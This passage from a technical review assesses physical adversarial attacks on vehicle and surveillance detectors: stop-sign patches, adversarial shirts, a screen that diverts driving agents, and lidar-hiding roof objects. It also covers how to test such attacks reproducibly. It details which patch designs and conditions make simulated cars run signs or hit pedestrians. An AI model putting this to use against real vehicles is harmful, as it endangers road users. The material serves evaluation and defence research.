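YOLOv2 missed most of the signs even without a patch, so the contrast between 71.2% and zero is less striking than it looks. The 71.2% is for an attack called RP2 on YOLOv2, averaged over all nine distance ranges. YOLOv2 could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and its average miss rate for the clean sign was 66.4%, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

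The random deletions may also have favoured the car. Successive frames of a real video look alike, so a detector tends to miss a sign several times in a row. Deleting frames independently spreads the misses out, so the tracker is less likely to lose the sign.

Wang and colleagues next redesigned the attacks for a moving car. Earlier attackers had optimized their patches over a uniform range of sign sizes. But a sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car approaching at constant speed v with a camera taking η frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of sign width is

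dF/ds = ηLf / (v·s²)

The car therefore sees the sign at small sizes for much longer than at large ones, so the redesigned attacks sampled each size s in proportion to 1/s². They covered only distances from the point where the detector first detects a clean sign to the point where the car can no longer stop in time. The table includes only the speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

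| Attack and detector | Average success against the detector, original → redesigned | Stop-line violations, original | Stop-line violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

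The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a lower average success rate than the original RP2 attack, yet it made the car run the sign in most runs at 30 and 35 mph. The average success rate against a detector is therefore a poor way to predict which attack is more dangerous on the road. (The 10% result at 25 mph needed an extra adjustment to the patch.)

The study's later tests also limit its claim that earlier attacks had no system-level effect. At 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the patch works best. An existing adversarial T-shirt also led to collisions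 with pedestrians in about 47% of runs, compared with 82% after the redesign.

### PASS as a common platform

A year earlier, Shen and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the 2023 study, had proposed PASS, a shared platform for such tests. They argued that system-level results are comparable only if researchers use the same driving scenario and calculate scores the same way.

PASS has six modules. One contains the driving system, another contains the simulated car and its surroundings, and a third, the bridge, passes sensor data and driving commands between them. Two more hold attacks and defences, and the last calculates scores such as the rates of collisions and stop-line violations. Users can replace the detector or tracker by editing a configuration file.

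The researchers demonstrated PASS with three stop-sign attacks in 45 settings that combined five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. ShapeShifter, the attack that Braunegg and colleagues adapted for APRICOT, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but caused violations only at 10 mph, when the car spent enough time near the sign for the tracker to delete it. RP2 and the third attack, SIB, never caused a violation. According to the project page for *SoK*, the team failed to reproduce SIB and instead deleted detections at the rates reported in the original SIB paper.

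To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues compared the detector's confidence in one simulated drive towards a ShapeShifter sign with its confidence in 20 real drives. The correlation averaged 0.75, which they consider high enough for security tests. But confidence tends to rise as a car approaches any sign, and this alone could produce a high correlation. The correlation would also be the same if the simulated scores were all too high or too low by a fixed amount. They checked only one attack, so the result gives little reason to trust the simulator for others.

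The team planned to release PASS to everyone, but as of November 2025 the project page still offered the code only to selected collaborators. Most researchers therefore could not use it as a common test.

### Public driving agents on the CARLA Leaderboard

Since 2019, research teams have submitted complete driving programs, called agents, to the CARLA Leaderboard competition. Many have published their code, so anyone can attack the same agent. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three camera-based agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code or settings for the main tests.

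The attacker could inspect the agent's vision model but had no access to its other modules. Wong and colleagues made separate patches for each agent and placed them on a straight road and at a right turn in one CARLA town. They used the Leaderboard's records to define success. A stopping attack had to prevent the car from completing its route, and a steering attack had to make it leave its lane.

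The stopping patches worked against all three agents. Against TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch made without allowing for colour changes and blur stopped the car. Each of these tests gave the same result three times. Because the random-noise patch failed, the results are good evidence that the pattern itself stopped the car.

The steering patches failed, although they misled the vision models. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which are points that the car should drive through, and the patches shifted these points in the intended direction. But both agents have a rule to ignore waypoints that point too far from the next GPS target on the route. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. In NEAT, the attack still failed, probably because the controller that turns waypoints into steering smoothed out the change. Wong and colleagues calculate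 that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

These steering attacks would have counted as successes in a test of the vision models alone. The stopping results may overstate how well the attacks work, because Wong and colleagues turned off the simulator's lighting on the patches after finding that it bleached their colours. The simulated patches therefore lacked the shadows and glare that a real patch on a road would have.

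GPS rules do not protect TCP against every attack. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the victim and changed the patch on it in response to the victim's driving. They diverted TCP to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 simulated routes, and succeeded equally often against another agent, SimLingo. Unlike a fixed patch, which the victim passes within a few seconds, the screen can keep correcting the victim's course.

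The time an attack stays in view also mattered in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested whether a patch resembling a red flower on pedestrians' shirts could make the driving agent SimLingo stop for a stop sign that was not there. With one standing pedestrian, the agent reported stop signs about 18 times per run, compared with 10 times for an ordinary shirt, but it did not stop for one in any of the 10 runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of the patch and walked along with the car, the agent stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

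The controls weaken the case for the adversarial pattern. Two walking pedestrians with the adversarial pattern stopped the car in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the unaltered flower and 1 of 10 for ordinary shirts. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the pattern and the flower about 65% of the time. There is stronger evidence that walking matters, since the car stopped 5 times for walking pedestrians and never for standing ones.

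### MetAdv and real vehicles

*MetAdv* is an attempt to connect this kind of simulation to physical cars. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetAdv*, describe a platform with three layers:

- The top layer provides a common interface for choosing attacks, driving models and scores.
- The middle layer runs the scene in CARLA, including the car's movements and its simulated sensors.
- The bottom layer passes driving commands from the simulation to physical vehicles.

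MetAdv includes 23 digital attacks and 10 physical ones. The physical attacks include DAS and FCA, two of the car camouflages in the DCI dataset. MetAdv uses the same two-renderer method as DCI, so the camouflaged object may also not quite match its background.

Liu and colleagues report that MetAdv works with Apollo and OpenPilot, two small laboratory vehicles and several commercial cars, including the Tesla Model 3 and Xiaomi SU7. They have also installed it in a driving cockpit, where a person can take over from the software while instruments record brain activity and eye movements. They propose measuring a system's robustness by comparing how often drivers take over.

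The three-page paper has no measured results for any of this. It does not report how often the 10 physical attacks succeeded, whether any of them fooled a commercial car, or whether simulated and real runs had the same outcome. The paper describes a connection to vehicles, but its value for predicting real attacks remains untested. Sending a simulator's commands to a car also does not test the car's camera. Testing the camera requires putting the printed or painted object in front of it. *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) describes a similar connection to physical vehicles for driving models that use language.

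### When to run a system-level test

Researchers need a system-level test to claim that an attack causes crashes or traffic violations, or that a defence prevents them. With matched images, they can compare detectors, or check whether a defence restores missed detections, more precisely and with less effort. A useful approach is to screen many attacks on matched images and then test the strongest in a driving system. The screening should focus on the distances at which the car has to decide, because averaging over all distances could screen out the most dangerous attack.

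The agent must first do the task properly without an attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues checked 27 public agents and found only one, SimLingo, that stopped at stop signs and otherwise kept driving. An attack that hides stop signs would appear to succeed against many of the others, which may run the signs even without the attack. SimLingo also behaved differently in identical runs, so each condition needs more than one run.

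The Leaderboard's summary score can hide what went wrong. As *AD²* (2026) explains, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. Running one stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8. A car that runs one sign and finishes the route scores 80, the same as a car that obeys every rule but stalls after 80% of the route. Researchers should report stops, collisions and violations separately. They can also count near misses, since collisions may be too rare to compare. *Off the Rails* (2026) used the time left before impact to identify cases in which the planner DiffusionDrive came too close to a collision. A patch raised the share of these cases from 4.9% to 22.8%.

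The main drawback of testing whole driving systems is that results from different agents are hard to compare. Each agent has its own cameras, planner and safety rules, and Wong and colleagues had to use patches of different resolutions because the agents' cameras differed. If a patch stops one agent but not another, the reason could be the vision model, the camera, the controller or the patch itself. Switching off one module at a time, as Wong and colleagues did with the GPS rules, can help identify the cause.

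Tests on simplified driving systems can also mislead because, as the survey of sensor attacks *SoK* (2025) points out, real systems switch between algorithms depending on the situation. For example, one published attack relies on small errors in detecting a parked car to produce a large error in its predicted movement, but Apollo would not predict any movement for a parked car. A result from a public agent or a home-made system therefore cannot give a violation rate for commercial cars.

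To compare two attacks, researchers should keep the agent, its settings, the route, the speed and the patch size the same, and run each attack many times alongside clean and random-noise controls. They should also save the detector's output from the same runs. If the car stops safely, they can then tell whether the detector worked correctly despite the patch or the rest of the system corrected the detector's mistake.

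## Running a repeatable test with real objects

Tests with real objects and a real camera don't rely on a model of light or lenses, but the testers have to keep the conditions the same by hand. Several research groups have written procedures for this, though none has the standing of the codified tests for biometric systems.

### Stationary and drive-by tests

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) knew of no standard way to test a physical attack, so in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* they proposed a stationary test followed by a test from a moving car. This was the first procedure to be widely copied. The paper also introduced RP2, one of the stop-sign attacks in the driving tests above.

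In the stationary test, the tester photographs an unaltered sign from a set of measured distances and angles, keeping the camera at about the same height. The tester then photographs the altered sign from the same positions and runs an image classifier on both sets. The success rate is

ASR = (positions where the clean sign is classified correctly and the altered sign as the target class) / (positions where the clean sign is classified correctly)

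This formula leaves out positions where the classifier would have failed anyway. Eykholt and colleagues used 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60°.

For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph, and stopped recording as they passed. They did this with a clean sign and an altered one, classified every tenth frame, and applied a similar formula. They skipped frames because they expected a self-driving car to do so and then take a majority vote. Using every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

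"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested two classifiers: LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German ones. The attacks aimed to make the classifiers misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Attack on a stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
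| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 67% | not given |
| Black and white abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary rate depends heavily on which positions are tested. A car at 20 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 22 feet to stop, and 12 of the 15 positions are closer than that. The graffiti stickers failed at five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and succeeded at every position 15 feet or more away. Their 67% success rate therefore understates the danger to an approaching car. Anyone who uses this test should publish the result for each position, as Eykholt and colleagues did, so that readers can see the results at the distances that matter to them.

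The drive-by rate is calculated from few frames. At 20 mph the approach takes about 8.5 seconds, so a camera recording 30 frames per second would provide about 26 frames after the sampling. The clean and altered frames also come from separate drives, so they can't be paired by position. This did not affect the result here because the classifiers recognized the clean sign in every frame, but it would with a less accurate model.

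Eykholt and colleagues did not control the light, which ranged from indoor lamps to daylight. They also cropped each image by hand so that the altered signs would match the clean images used to design the attack. When they cropped the images at random instead, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% for LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% for GTSRB-CNN. A second laboratory that cropped differently could therefore measure a success rate 20 to 30 percentage points lower.

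The only baseline was the unaltered sign, so the test lacks a control with plain stickers of the same size. Requiring a particular wrong class makes an accidental success less likely, though LISA-CNN had only 17 classes.

The results also apply only to classifiers, which receive an image of the sign alone. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data that Eykholt's team had shared, and reported that the signs did not fool standard detectors, which must also locate the sign. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of RP2 could fool detectors too.

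Later papers have used the drive-by test in different ways. *GRAPHITE* (2020) filmed two altered stop signs from a vehicle driving towards them in a private lot, and the attacks succeeded in 97.5% and 82.1% of frames. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) used a "drive-through" test, in which a camera moved towards printed signs pinned to a white wall. Both papers measured success during an approach, but the surroundings and movement differed too much for their success rates to be ranked together.

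### Screens on cardboard figures

A person is harder to hold constant than a road sign. People shift their weight between recordings, and a patch on a shirt creases. Bagley and colleagues avoid both problems by using life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities and showing the patches on a flat screen. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Set up a figure and the screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and place the camera at a chosen distance and angle.
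2. Record the figure with a black screen, with random noise on the screen, and with each patch in turn.
3. Extract frames from each recording, run the detector on them and note the highest detection score in each frame.
4. Average these scores for each patch.
5. Repeat at other positions and with other figures.

The test used six figures, including Taylor Swift, John Cena and Danny DeVito, at distances from 2 to 9 metres and viewing angles from −45° to +45° horizontally and −20° to +20° vertically. Because the tester changes the patch without touching the figure, every patch appears at the same place, size and angle. Researchers can therefore compare patches with a real camera under matched conditions that they otherwise get only in a simulator, and they don't have to reprint and remount each patch.

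The average score avoids choosing a confidence threshold, but patches with the same average can perform very differently. Suppose one patch lowers the score to 0.45 in every frame, while another lowers it to 0 in half the frames and leaves it at 0.90 in the rest. Both average 0.45, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first patch hides the person in every frame and the second in only half of them. A laboratory using this protocol should also publish the score for each frame.

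Taking the highest score in the frame can also make a successful patch look like a failure. For the detector YOLOv2, Bagley and colleagues used the objectness score, which does not depend on the kind of object. A chair in the background, or the screen itself, could keep that score high after the patch has hidden the figure. A recording of the room with the screen but no figure would reveal the problem.

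Bagley and colleagues found that their patches tended to lower the score more than AdvPatch, the older hiding attack, at most distances and angles. All the patches generally became less effective with distance, but the scores had large spikes in a number of cases. The researchers call the patches' performance erratic and suggest that ambient light and losses in the camera contributed. The results only roughly matched their expectation that the patches would work best from straight ahead and steadily worse to either side.

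Even with controlled lighting and a fixed patch position, results evidently do not change smoothly with distance. A spike at one distance could come from how the patch works at that size in the image, or from how the equipment happened to be set up that day. Testers can tell which by taking the equipment down, setting it up again and repeating the measurement. Bagley and colleagues do not describe such repeats, so small differences between patches at a single distance deserve little weight.

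The equipment also simplifies the attack. A screen emits its own light, so the patch does not darken in shade as paper would. The patch also does not have to be printed, so Bagley and colleagues dropped the usual penalty for unprintable colours. The cardboard figure is flat and looks narrower as the camera moves to the side, whereas a real person has depth. The controls partly account for this because the black and random screens appear on the same flat figure. But the protocol only compares patches on a screen, and they could rank differently when printed on T-shirts.

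Bagley and colleagues also tested AdvPatch and one of their own patches on real people, who turned, moved sideways and stretched out their limbs. The patches failed to hide them in most cases involving rotation or sideways movement. Because the people could only approximately repeat their poses for the second patch, Bagley and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly. The trials therefore can't show which patch is better, but they are a reason for caution about the cardboard results.

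The published cut-out results also cover only the white-box case, because Bagley and colleagues left out their disappointing physical tests on other detectors. Their protocol was well suited to reporting those failures. Anyone who adopts it should choose the detectors before recording and publish the results for all of them.

### Stop signs and a small vehicle

Most laboratories have no road to test on, but many could afford a model of one. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches with a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle with a front camera and an onboard computer that ran the detector, YOLOv5n. They trained the detector on traffic signs pasted into backgrounds from the same camera, with that camera's lens distortion added. They designed the patches, which resembled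 a peacock, a dog and a bear, against YOLOv5m, a larger detector trained on the same data.

For each test, they fixed a patch to a stop sign, measured the distance to the camera and ran the detector for 15 seconds while the car and sign stood still. They recorded the detector's confidence that it saw a stop sign and averaged it over the 15 seconds. They combined:

- 5 patches (the three pictures, a white square and a black square)
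- 3 sizes
- 3 places on the sign
- 5 distances, from 0.30 to 0.90 metres

That makes 225 combinations, or about 56 minutes of recording, plus the time to mount the patches and record the clean sign. The table shows how much the small and large patches changed the confidence, averaged over the three places. "Plain" is the mean for the white and black squares, and "picture" is the mean for the three adversarial patches.

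| Distance | Clean sign | Small, plain | Small, picture | Large, plain | Large, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The largest drops in confidence are poor evidence that the adversarial pictures worked. At 0.30 metres, large plain squares caused nearly three quarters of the drop that the large pictures caused, and from 0.45 metres on they lowered confidence at least as much as the pictures did. The best evidence comes from the small patches at the shortest distance, where the pictures lowered confidence by 0.18 and the plain squares had almost no effect.

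D'Urso and colleagues recognize that plain squares sometimes matched or beat the pictures, and they recommend using plain squares as controls in every physical test. However, their statement that the pictures reduced confidence "across configurations" is too broad, because confidence rose slightly in 8 of the 45 combinations of picture, size and distance. Even the largest average drop left confidence at about 0.42, so a system with a threshold of 0.30 would often still have detected the sign.

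The short distances mean little outside this setup. A large patch filled about 14% of the image at 0.30 metres. At 0.90 metres, where the pictures had almost no effect, it would fill about a ninth of that, or 1.6%. To compare this test with one on a full-size sign, a reader would need the sign's width in pixels at each distance.

The clean sign's confidence also varied by 0.19 between distances and did not fall steadily as the sign moved away, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are probably not meaningful. Recording for longer would not help much. If σ_b is the variation between separate setups and σ_w the variation between frames within one setup, the standard error of an average over m setups with n frames each is roughly

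SE = √(σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(m·n))

Suppose that both kinds of variation are 0.10. One setup with 450 frames, which is 15 seconds at 30 frames per second, has a standard error of 0.10. Five setups with only 10 frames each have a standard error of 0.047. Removing and remounting the patch four times therefore provides much more information than extending the recording. (The formula treats frames within a setup as independent, which flatters the long recording.)

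D'Urso and colleagues did not vary the lighting, and the car never moved. They plan to connect the detector to the brakes and measure where the car stops, which would make the protocol a small version of the driving tests in the previous section.

### Objects that hide a car from a laser scanner

Attacks on lidar detectors depend more on an object's shape than on its colours, because the detectors receive a cloud of measured points instead of a picture. An attacker can put a strangely shaped object on the roof of a car so that the detector misses the car.

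Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, complain that few researchers in this area share their code and that differences in hardware prevent fair comparisons. They propose a protocol that doesn't depend on any one device:

1. Start with a digital sphere on the roof of a car and reshape it to lower the detector's scores, with limits on how far it can shift and a penalty for rough surfaces.
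2. Insert it into recorded laser scans by calculating which beams would hit it. The scans come from KITTI, a public collection of real drives, and include 25,844 cars with more than ten measured points each.
3. Test the object on scans from CARLA, including four driving scenarios, such as another car cutting in.
4. Report how far the attack lowers mAP, both for three-dimensional boxes and for their outlines seen from above, at an IoU threshold of 0.7.
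5. Report the object's volume, its area from above, its smoothness and how far its shape has moved from the sphere.

The success rate is the relative fall in the score, the same formula PADetBench uses. Cheng and colleagues also tested the unaltered sphere, which serves the same purpose as a blank patch. The table shows success rates for three-dimensional boxes with four of their five detectors.

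| Detector | KITTI, sphere | KITTI, optimized object | CARLA, sphere | CARLA, optimized object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15% | 37% | 48% | 62% |
| PV-RCNN | 22% | 31% | 41% | 41% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| SECOND | 10% | 17% | 47% | 46% |

On the recorded scans, the optimized shape clearly had more effect than the sphere. On the simulated scans, it had no advantage over the sphere against three of these detectors. Cheng and colleagues write that their object "transfers well across datasets", but for those three detectors any large object on the roof would apparently have worked as well. The driving scenarios provide better evidence that the shape matters. In the scenario where a car cut in, the fifth detector, PointPillars, had an mAP of 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.36 or less with the optimized objects.

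The object's size needs checking before anyone repeats the test. Cheng and colleagues scale a unit sphere by 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 metres. If those numbers are radii, as their description implies, the object starts out 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre tall. If they are widths, it is half that size. The difference could change the result considerably, because the team found that objects with a larger area seen from above worked better against detectors they were not designed for.

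Despite its title, the formal protocol leaves out physical tests because of their cost, their complexity and the lack of standard setups. Cheng and colleagues did 3D-print one object, put it on a small car and scan it with a real lidar, and they report that the attack worked. They give no success rate, so the trial shows that the attack can work on a real device but not how well the simulation predicts real results.

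They also set the strength of every laser reflection to zero. This makes different scanners easier to compare, since each measures reflections differently. But a real scanner would record how strongly the printed plastic reflects, and that information could help a detector or confuse it.

*AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports an average real-world success rate of 71.4% as the distance changed over 12 metres, with objects that a person can build by hand. Combining such trials with the scores and controls of Cheng and colleagues would make a better physical protocol than either alone. The newest shared lidar tests do not use real objects. The benchmark *ATLAS* (2026) simulates attacks that add or remove points in recorded drives, and the toolkit *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) runs software attacks on point clouds.

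### Scores for more than success

Some attacks succeed often but are impractical because they are expensive or so conspicuous that somebody would remove them. *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey that now covers 86 attack methods, proposes a single score that accounts for this. The score, called hiPAA ("hexagonal indicator of Physical Adversarial Attack"), is a weighted sum of six parts, each ranging from 0 to 1.

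The table applies it to two attacks from the survey. One is a printed patch that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster. The other is a sticker on the camera's lens.

| Part | Weight | How Wei and colleagues score it | Toaster patch | Lens sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.3 | Relative fall in the model's accuracy | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | How many of six factors the study considered | 0.67 | 0.33 |
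| Stealthiness | 0.2 | Ratings by 30 people | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetics | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Practicability | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Economics | 0.1 | Cost, with cheaper attacks scoring higher | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| hiPAA | | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The two attacks have the same total, although one removed all of the model's accuracy and the other about half, a difference a defender would want to know about. Doubling the weight of effectiveness would put the patch well ahead, while the sticker would benefit if stealthiness counted double. Wei and colleagues accept that fixed weights do not suit every situation and suggest that future versions let users set their own.

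The robustness part has a more basic flaw. It lists six changes (model, light, background, distance, angle and rotation) and credits an attack for each one its designers considered, so a patch that failed at every distance could score as well as one that worked at all of them. The effectiveness part comes from each attack's original paper, with whatever camera, model and metric its designers chose, so Wei and colleagues advise caution. The score therefore cannot replace a common test, but its six parts are worth reporting separately.

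In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that success in single frames is too limited a measure of attacks on surveillance cameras. They want researchers to report whether the effect persists over time and works across different sensors, and whether a person could realistically wear or carry the adversarial object. They also want tests at different distances and with different cameras.

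Persistence matters because surveillance software, like driving systems, usually has a tracker. Two patches might each hide a tracked person in 50 of 100 frames. The tracker will keep following the person if the patch works in every other frame, but if it works in 50 consecutive frames, the tracker will probably lose the person and may treat them as somebody new when they reappear. Researchers can distinguish the two patches by reporting the longest run of missed frames and the number of times the tracker changes the identity it assigns to the person.

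Tests should also use several sensors. Many cameras that work at night combine visible light with infrared, so a shirt that hides its wearer only in visible light may not work against them. Some attacks use clothing that changes when heated, and testers should record it both heated and unheated.

Dela Cruz and colleagues sort these demands into five successive stages: digital tests, physical tests in a laboratory, changes of distance and camera, persistence over time, and several sensors together. They find that most papers cover only the early stages. Bagley and colleagues' cut-out test, for example, varies distance and angle but uses a screen that nobody would wear and does not measure tracking. Readers can use the stages to see what a study is missing, but not as a test procedure, because they don't specify how many cameras to use, how long to record or what result would count as robust.

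### A checklist for a second laboratory

None of these protocols includes everything another laboratory would need to repeat a result. The list below combines their useful parts and fills the gaps.

- **Attack:** Publish the full-resolution image or 3D model, its physical dimensions and the material. For a 3D object, state whether each dimension is a radius or a full width.
- **Colour:** Name the printer and paper, or the screen and its brightness setting. Photograph a standard colour chart beside the attack, because small colour shifts can matter. In physical tests of patches against YOLO, Saukh's team at Graz University of Technology found that success depended notably on brightness and hue, as well as on size, position and rotation.
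- **Target:** Give the size and material of the sign, figure or vehicle. Measure the position of the patch from a fixed edge, since "on the chest" is too vague.
- **Camera:** Record the model, lens, resolution, frame rate and video compression. Lock the exposure and white balance, or state that they were automatic, because an automatic camera may change the whole image when a bright patch appears.
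- **Positions:** List every distance, angle and camera height, with the width of the target in pixels. For a moving test, add the speed and the rule for choosing frames.
- **Light:** Measure it at the target and note where it comes from. Several light levels, as in APDE's physical check, are repeatable only if each has a number. Outdoors, add the time and weather.
- **Controls:** At every position, record the clean target, a blank patch and a random pattern of the same size in the same place. If the score is the highest in the frame, also record the scene without the target.
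- **Repeats:** Take the setup apart and rebuild it several times, and show the patches in a different random order each time. Report the result of each setup, so that readers can see how much the results vary.
- **Model:** Share the exact weights, the software version, the input size and any cropping. A name such as "YOLOv5" covers several models of different sizes.
- **Scoring:** State the formula, the confidence and overlap thresholds, and whether any error counts or only the intended one. Publish the detector's output for each frame, so that others can apply a different formula.
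- **Failures:** Choose the patches, detectors and positions before the test and report all of them. Share the original recordings, including those in which the attack did nothing.
- **Calibration:** The second laboratory should run the controls first. If its scores for the clean target and random pattern differ from the published ones by more than the original repeats did, it should find the cause before testing the attack.

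## Checking whether controlled results hold in varied conditions

Two laboratories could follow the same protocol and get the same result, yet the attack might behave differently on another street or in different light. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to learn from the test. A controlled test may predict how often an attack will work elsewhere, how attacks rank by strength or detectors by resistance, or how a condition affects an attack, such as how much it weakens as the camera moves away.

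A test can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Robotics researchers have compared all three with real trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot-control models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 trials in three simulators and 1,115 on a real robot. The study does not involve attacks, but its measures would work for patches too. One is Spearman's rank correlation:

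ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same in both tests, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Rank correlation treats a swap between two nearly equal items the same as a swap between two very different ones. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), where lower is better, accounts for the size of the mistake. For each item, it finds the largest real-world gap between that item and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all items.

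The best simulator, REALM, had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the real trials. Another, VLA-Arena, ranked the models perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had a correlation of 0 when they changed how the scene looked. A simulator can therefore be a good guide to one condition and useless for another. (With only five models, a random order would reach 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, so these correlations are rough.)

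### Synthetic and real road signs

Hingun and colleagues made a similar comparison for patches, testing the same detectors on REAP-S and on a simpler test of the kind common in earlier papers. For the simpler test, they rotated one computer-drawn image of each type of sign by up to 15° and pasted it at a random place on a background photograph. The table shows the attack success rates for the small patch, in percent.

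| Detector | Synthetic signs | REAP-S | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 34 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 50 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 29 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 | 39 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 | 61 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 | 23 |

The levels on synthetic signs were far too high compared with those on REAP-S. Differences in the detectors' baseline accuracy don't explain this, because Hingun and colleagues set the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests.

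The ranking of the three ordinary detectors changed less. Faster R-CNN and YOLOF swapped places, but they were only 0.3 points apart on REAP-S, and the MMRV for the three detectors is just 0.2 points. These results are for one attack with one optimizer. With the three other combinations of attack and optimizer the researchers tried on REAP-S, YOLOF was again more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN, by 2 to 9 points, and DINO was always the least vulnerable.

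The synthetic test is more seriously wrong when the adversarially trained detectors are included. The trained YOLOF looked as vulnerable as the ordinary Faster R-CNN on synthetic signs, but on REAP-S, patches succeeded against it only about a third as often as against Faster R-CNN. Relying on the synthetic test would therefore have meant greatly underestimating the value of adversarial training. Across all six detectors, the rank correlation is 0.71 and the MMRV is 11 points.

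Hingun and colleagues also compared success rates for different types of sign. Their published figures for the 11 types suggest that the two tests rank them similarly, with rank correlations of about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF, although the researchers saw no clear relationship. Some of this agreement probably comes from size, since the same patch covers more of a small sign in either test.

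The synthetic test has a different problem in that many of its results are at the maximum. Patches against YOLOF succeeded on essentially all synthetic signs of seven types, but on REAP-S the success rates for those types ranged from 25% to 89%. A test cannot rank signs, attacks or detectors when every success rate is 100%, so its designers should choose a patch size that allows the rates to differ.

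The researchers also trained separate patches for each test, so the signs were not the only difference. An additional experiment suggests that the separate training is not the main cause of the gap. When they put patches trained on synthetic signs into the REAP-S photographs, success rates against the adversarially trained detectors fell from 43.9% to 2.7% for Faster R-CNN, from 73.4% to 12.2% for YOLOF and from 22.6% to 0.4% for DINO. They did not report this check for the ordinary detectors.

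Lighting probably accounts for a large part of the gap. Leaving out REAP's light correction raised the success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, a little under half the gap in each case. Differences in the size, angle and condition of the signs may explain much of the rest. The synthetic test's settings also matter, since changing only the rotation range shifted the rates for many signs by as much as 20 to 40 points.

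REAP-S's levels are more believable because its photographs are more varied and its lighting is more realistic. But REAP-S is still a rendered test, and only tests of printed patches could show which levels are right for them.

### Averages that agree by accident

For AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang compared rendered patches with printed ones. They photographed each of their seven scenes from many positions and used 3D Gaussian splatting to build a 3D model of it from thousands of small, soft-edged blobs. They then attached the patch to the object's surface in the model. For every photograph of the printed patch, they rendered the model from the same camera position and ran the same classifier on both images.

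They also tried a simpler method that tilts a flat picture of the patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it onto the rendered scene. The table gives the success rates in percent.

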